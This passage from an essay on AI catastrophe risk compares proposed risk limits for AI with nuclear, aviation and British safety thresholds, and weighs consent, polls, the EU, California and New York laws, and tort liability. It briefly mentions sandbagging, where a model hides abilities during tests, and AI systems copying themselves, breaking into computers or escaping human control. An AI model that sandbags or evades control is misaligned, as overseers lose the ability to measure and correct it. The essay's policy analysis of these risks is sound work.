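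The worry goes back to Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God. If the stakes can be as large as we like, any probability above zero can outweigh everything else. Counting future people raises the stakes a lot. On one of Bostrom's conservative estimates, 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, so a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Some of his other estimates are so large that even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> means an expected loss of trillions. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Nobody can run their life by such calculations, because even crossing a street probably has a greater than 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe.

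But ignoring small risks altogether doesn't work either. If we ignored any risk below one in a million, 10,000 projects could each take a risk just under that limit, and together they would have nearly a 1% chance of killing everyone. It seems best to follow Häggström and treat the 8,000 deaths as a very serious consideration that may not be decisive.

The dispute matters less at the levels of risk people quote for AI. A 2% risk means 160 million deaths on average, which is enough to take seriously without exotic mathematics. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

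### A limit for each release

A limit of 2% also means little until we know what it applies to. Häggström asks why, if it covers GPT-5, it would not also cover GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release has an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving them all falls below half at the 35th release, when it is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or 49.3%. The industry gets through 35 releases quickly, so anyone who accepts 2% each time soon accepts a worse than even chance of survival.

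To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Someone would also have to divide this allowance among competing companies, which no company can do alone.

But the releases may not be independent. Perhaps the 2% reflects doubt about a single training method, which either works for every model or fails the first time it matters. In that case, if the first model is safe, the next 34 are too, so the total risk is still only 2%. Later models will probably be more capable than earlier ones, though, so a good record with weak models is limited evidence about strong ones. The safest policy is to limit the total risk from all releases and require any company that wants to treat its latest release as harmless to explain why.

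### What regulators accept elsewhere

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to answer similar questions. American officials licensed nuclear reactors for years without calculating the chance of a serious accident. They made pessimistic assumptions about what could go wrong, required strong containment buildings and kept reactors away from cities. In 1975, a large study first showed how to estimate the risk of the usual type of reactor.

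The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, reports that in 1976 an advisory committee proposed limiting the chance of an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner to one in a million per reactor per year. In 1980 the committee suggested giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, so that one accident with a thousand deaths would count for more than a thousand accidents with one death each.

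In 1986 the commission decided that the chance of a reactor accident promptly killing an average person living within a mile should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. If a neighbour has a one in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other accident, the reactor may add at most one in two million. The commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. At that limit, a country with 100 reactors would expect one large release every 10,000 years.

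These figures are goals, and officials can't license a reactor on them alone. The policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced later decisions. The commission's advisers admitted that nobody could calculate such risks precisely, but thought the goals would help officials make more consistent decisions.

The American aviation regulator also sets a figure. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would have a 6% chance of ever suffering that particular failure. The guidance also requires engineers to assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely, and to show that its failure alone wouldn't be catastrophic. This second rule might be more useful for AI,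 because developers can apply it without estimating a probability. A developer would assume that its alignment training had failed and check that something else would prevent a catastrophe, then do the same for its monitoring.

For risks that people bear for the sake of society, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the chance of an accident that could kill 50 people or more is intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year.

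Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants proof that AI companies can reduce the risk of losing control to one in a hundred million a year, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Russell calls this "in line with nuclear reactor requirements", but it is 100 times stricter than the American guideline for a large release of radioactive material. He explains the figure better in a column by Koch, where he accepts a one in a million yearly risk of a meltdown because the benefits are clear and the safeguards measurable, and compares one in a hundred million to the danger of extinction from an asteroid.

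A stricter limit than the one for reactors makes sense because a reactor accident leaves most of the world alive. The table shows what each limit would mean if the event it covers killed all eight billion people.

| Limit | Set or proposed for | Average deaths per year if everyone were at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 a year | An accident that kills 50 or more (Health and Safety Executive) | 1.6 million |
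| 1 in a billion per hour | A catastrophic aircraft failure (FAA) | 70,000, for a system that runs all year |
| 1 in a million a year | A large release from a reactor (NRC) | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million a year | Loss of control of AI (Russell) | 80 |

Even Russell's limit permits 80 deaths a year on average, which is a lot for one industry but not out of proportion to the deaths people tolerate from others. He says companies admit to estimates between one in ten and one in three, which are more than ten million times his limit.

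No company seems likely to meet Russell's limit soon. By the rule of three, a company relying on experience alone would need 300 million years without a loss of control to show that it had met the limit. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts they have tested separately, but AI developers have no equivalent list of parts. With present methods, Russell's limit would amount to a ban. He would probably accept that, since he thinks the companies should have to supply the proof.

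Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. A figure for AI isn't a measured failure rate, so a defender of the companies might call the comparison unfair. But an aircraft maker this uncertain about a new plane wouldn't get permission to carry passengers.

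### Why companies limit ability instead

AI companies' own rules mostly don't use probabilities. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, in which testers rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human help. The highest rating became the model's overall rating and determined what OpenAI would allow itself to do with the model. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks.

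A rating of this kind describes what a model can do. The risk of catastrophe also depends on whether the model, or someone using it, tries to do something catastrophic, and on whether the safeguards hold. Suppose a model is certainly capable of causing a disaster, and the chance of a serious attempt is one in ten each year. The yearly risk is one in 100 if the safeguards fail against one attempt in ten, and one in 100,000 if they fail against one attempt in 10,000, but the model's rating is the same in both cases.

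On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI limits the full abilities to a small group of testers. That may be a sensible way to manage the danger, but outsiders can't tell from the word "Critical" whether OpenAI thinks the remaining risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

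The companies have a practical reason for working this way. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended server, but nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-million chance that it will take over the world. Early nuclear regulators also did without probabilities, but they could put a limit on how bad the worst accident would be and have the reactor built somewhere remote. Neither precaution is available for a superintelligence.

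Limits on ability also fail if a model hides the ability in tests, which is called sandbagging. Häggström notes that when OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging among the problems it was still looking into rather than those it tested for.

The limits can also change when they become inconvenient. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades aren't neutral, but anyone can compare the old commitments with the new ones.

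### Whose decision it is

The American nuclear advisers described setting safety criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger the neighbours should live with. Faust staked only his own soul, so Aaronson's Faust parameter doesn't establish how much risk a person may impose on others either.

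At present a few companies decide whether to take the risk. Russell has compared what AI executives are doing to Russian roulette, according to Fortune (2026). The companies' arrangements are more formal than the scene in Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, in which ten young men in a room drink Red Bull and wonder whether to flip a switch. Axios reports that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee in September. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment. Having someone so worried on the board is probably good for outsiders, but they didn't choose him and can't remove him.

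A doctor must explain the risks of an operation and get the patient's agreement, and the patient can refuse. Häggström's taxi driver follows the same rule when he asks his passengers before he jumps the bridge.

Häggström takes up a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out in extending this rule to large projects. If everyone exposed to a risk can veto it, one objector can stop any dam, power station or airport, and the technical progress that made people rich would end. If people can't veto it, some of them bear a risk they have refused, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Geoengineering to cool the whole planet raises the same difficulty, and Häggström considers it perhaps the closest comparison.

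Hansson suggested a solution in his other work on the ethics of risk. He argued that it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each benefits from being able to drive and from the ambulances and shops that depend on the roads. It is doubtful whether building superintelligence would meet this condition. A farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable danger on the shareholders of an AI company, and nobody has guaranteed her a share of the benefits.

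Häggström concludes that collective consent, rather than individual consent, suits decisions of this size. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, and says we have neither. He thinks people should have a say not only because of the risk of extinction, but also because even a success would upend the labour market and change every part of society. More recently he has asked for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

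A world majority would be hard to obtain, because no institution could hold the vote and many governments wouldn't let their citizens answer freely. An election in the United States would consult only about 4% of humanity. Even a worldwide vote would leave out children and future generations. We also don't normally think that 51% of a village may gamble with the lives of the other 49%, even for a large prize. Democracies do impose some deadly risks on minorities, for example by building roads, but the losers can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. Nobody could reverse an extinction, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority.

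Bostrom gives the strongest reason to doubt that consent should favour waiting. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he answers Yudkowsky and Soares by writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", of age and disease if nothing else. People who will die of cancer during a delay didn't agree to the delay. Anyone who says a majority can't impose a risky launch on those who object must therefore explain why it may impose a delay on people who would accept the risk and will die waiting.

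One answer is that we usually need people's permission to endanger them, but not to withhold dangerous help. A surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts the risk and will die without the operation, but not if it could also kill everyone else on the ward. The other patients' claim not to be killed is stronger than his claim to that treatment. This answer fits most people's sense of right and wrong, but someone who thinks only outcomes matter will reject it.

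### What the public wants

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent, but they give some idea of what people would say if asked for it. In a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

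Random error in a sample of that size is only about two percentage points either way. The wording is a bigger problem. The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would welcome it after enough proof, and few people will say they want something before it is safe. The survey also didn't tell respondents what would count as proof. Taken literally, proof of safety would mean no risk at all, a standard that no aircraft meets. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition when it published the results.

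A poll could better reflect the real choice by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for, say, cures for most diseases, and how long they would wait to halve that chance. Their answers might be as unstable as AI researchers' answers about dates. Still, the 5% is so low that a biased question probably can't explain all of it. There is no sign that most Americans have agreed to a race, and a poll of Americans can't show what people in India or Nigeria want.

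### What the law requires before release

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously before release, as makers of medicines, aircraft and reactors do. Because "safe" is too vague to enforce, he would start with behaviour that is obviously unacceptable. Developers would have to prove that a system won't copy itself, break into other computers, reveal national secrets or defame real people. If a system did any of these things, its developer would have to withdraw it at once. He calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

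The main laws on advanced AI require much less. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and the risks it covers include losing control of a model. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk it would accept and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. These rules are closer to a limit on risk than anything in American law, but each company chooses its own limit and doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

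Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. The act counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on a model.

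New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law.

These laws make companies publish explanations that journalists, employees and courts can hold them to. But a company that honestly reported a 5% chance of catastrophe could satisfy a rule that requires only disclosure. Duties that begin at release also come too late to prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

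Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence. He said one chief executive had told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate.

### Who would pay

The law can also make a company careful by requiring it to pay for the harm it does. In the United States, an outsider can sue a developer for negligence if she can show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. A company whose servers an AI agent broke into has a fairly good chance of showing both, once it knows whose agent was responsible. People whose email addresses leaked would find it harder to prove a loss worth suing over.

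New European rules on defective products will help some victims. They treat software as a product, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, and cover injury, damaged property and lost data without requiring the victim to prove negligence. But a research model that a company never put on the market probably isn't a product under these rules, so people harmed during training or testing would usually have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

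Liability works badly for very large losses because a company can't pay more than it has. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a 40-year-old American, human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $80 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so a 1% chance of ruin costs its owners $10 billion on average. Even if a court could still enforce the claim after an extinction, the owners would bear only one part in 8,000 of the expected loss. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because no insurer could pay such a claim either.

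In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, he argues, courts should make its developer pay extra for the risk it took. If an accident did $1 million of damage but had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected toll was 100 deaths. At $10 million a life, the developer would owe another $1 billion. A bill of that size, imposed while the developer could still pay it, would give it a strong reason to be careful.

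To calculate the damages, though, a judge would have to decide how likely the worse outcome had been, and expert witnesses would disagree about that at least as much as AI researchers disagree about extinction. The method also depends on small accidents coming first, because a developer whose first serious accident killed everyone would never pay anything.
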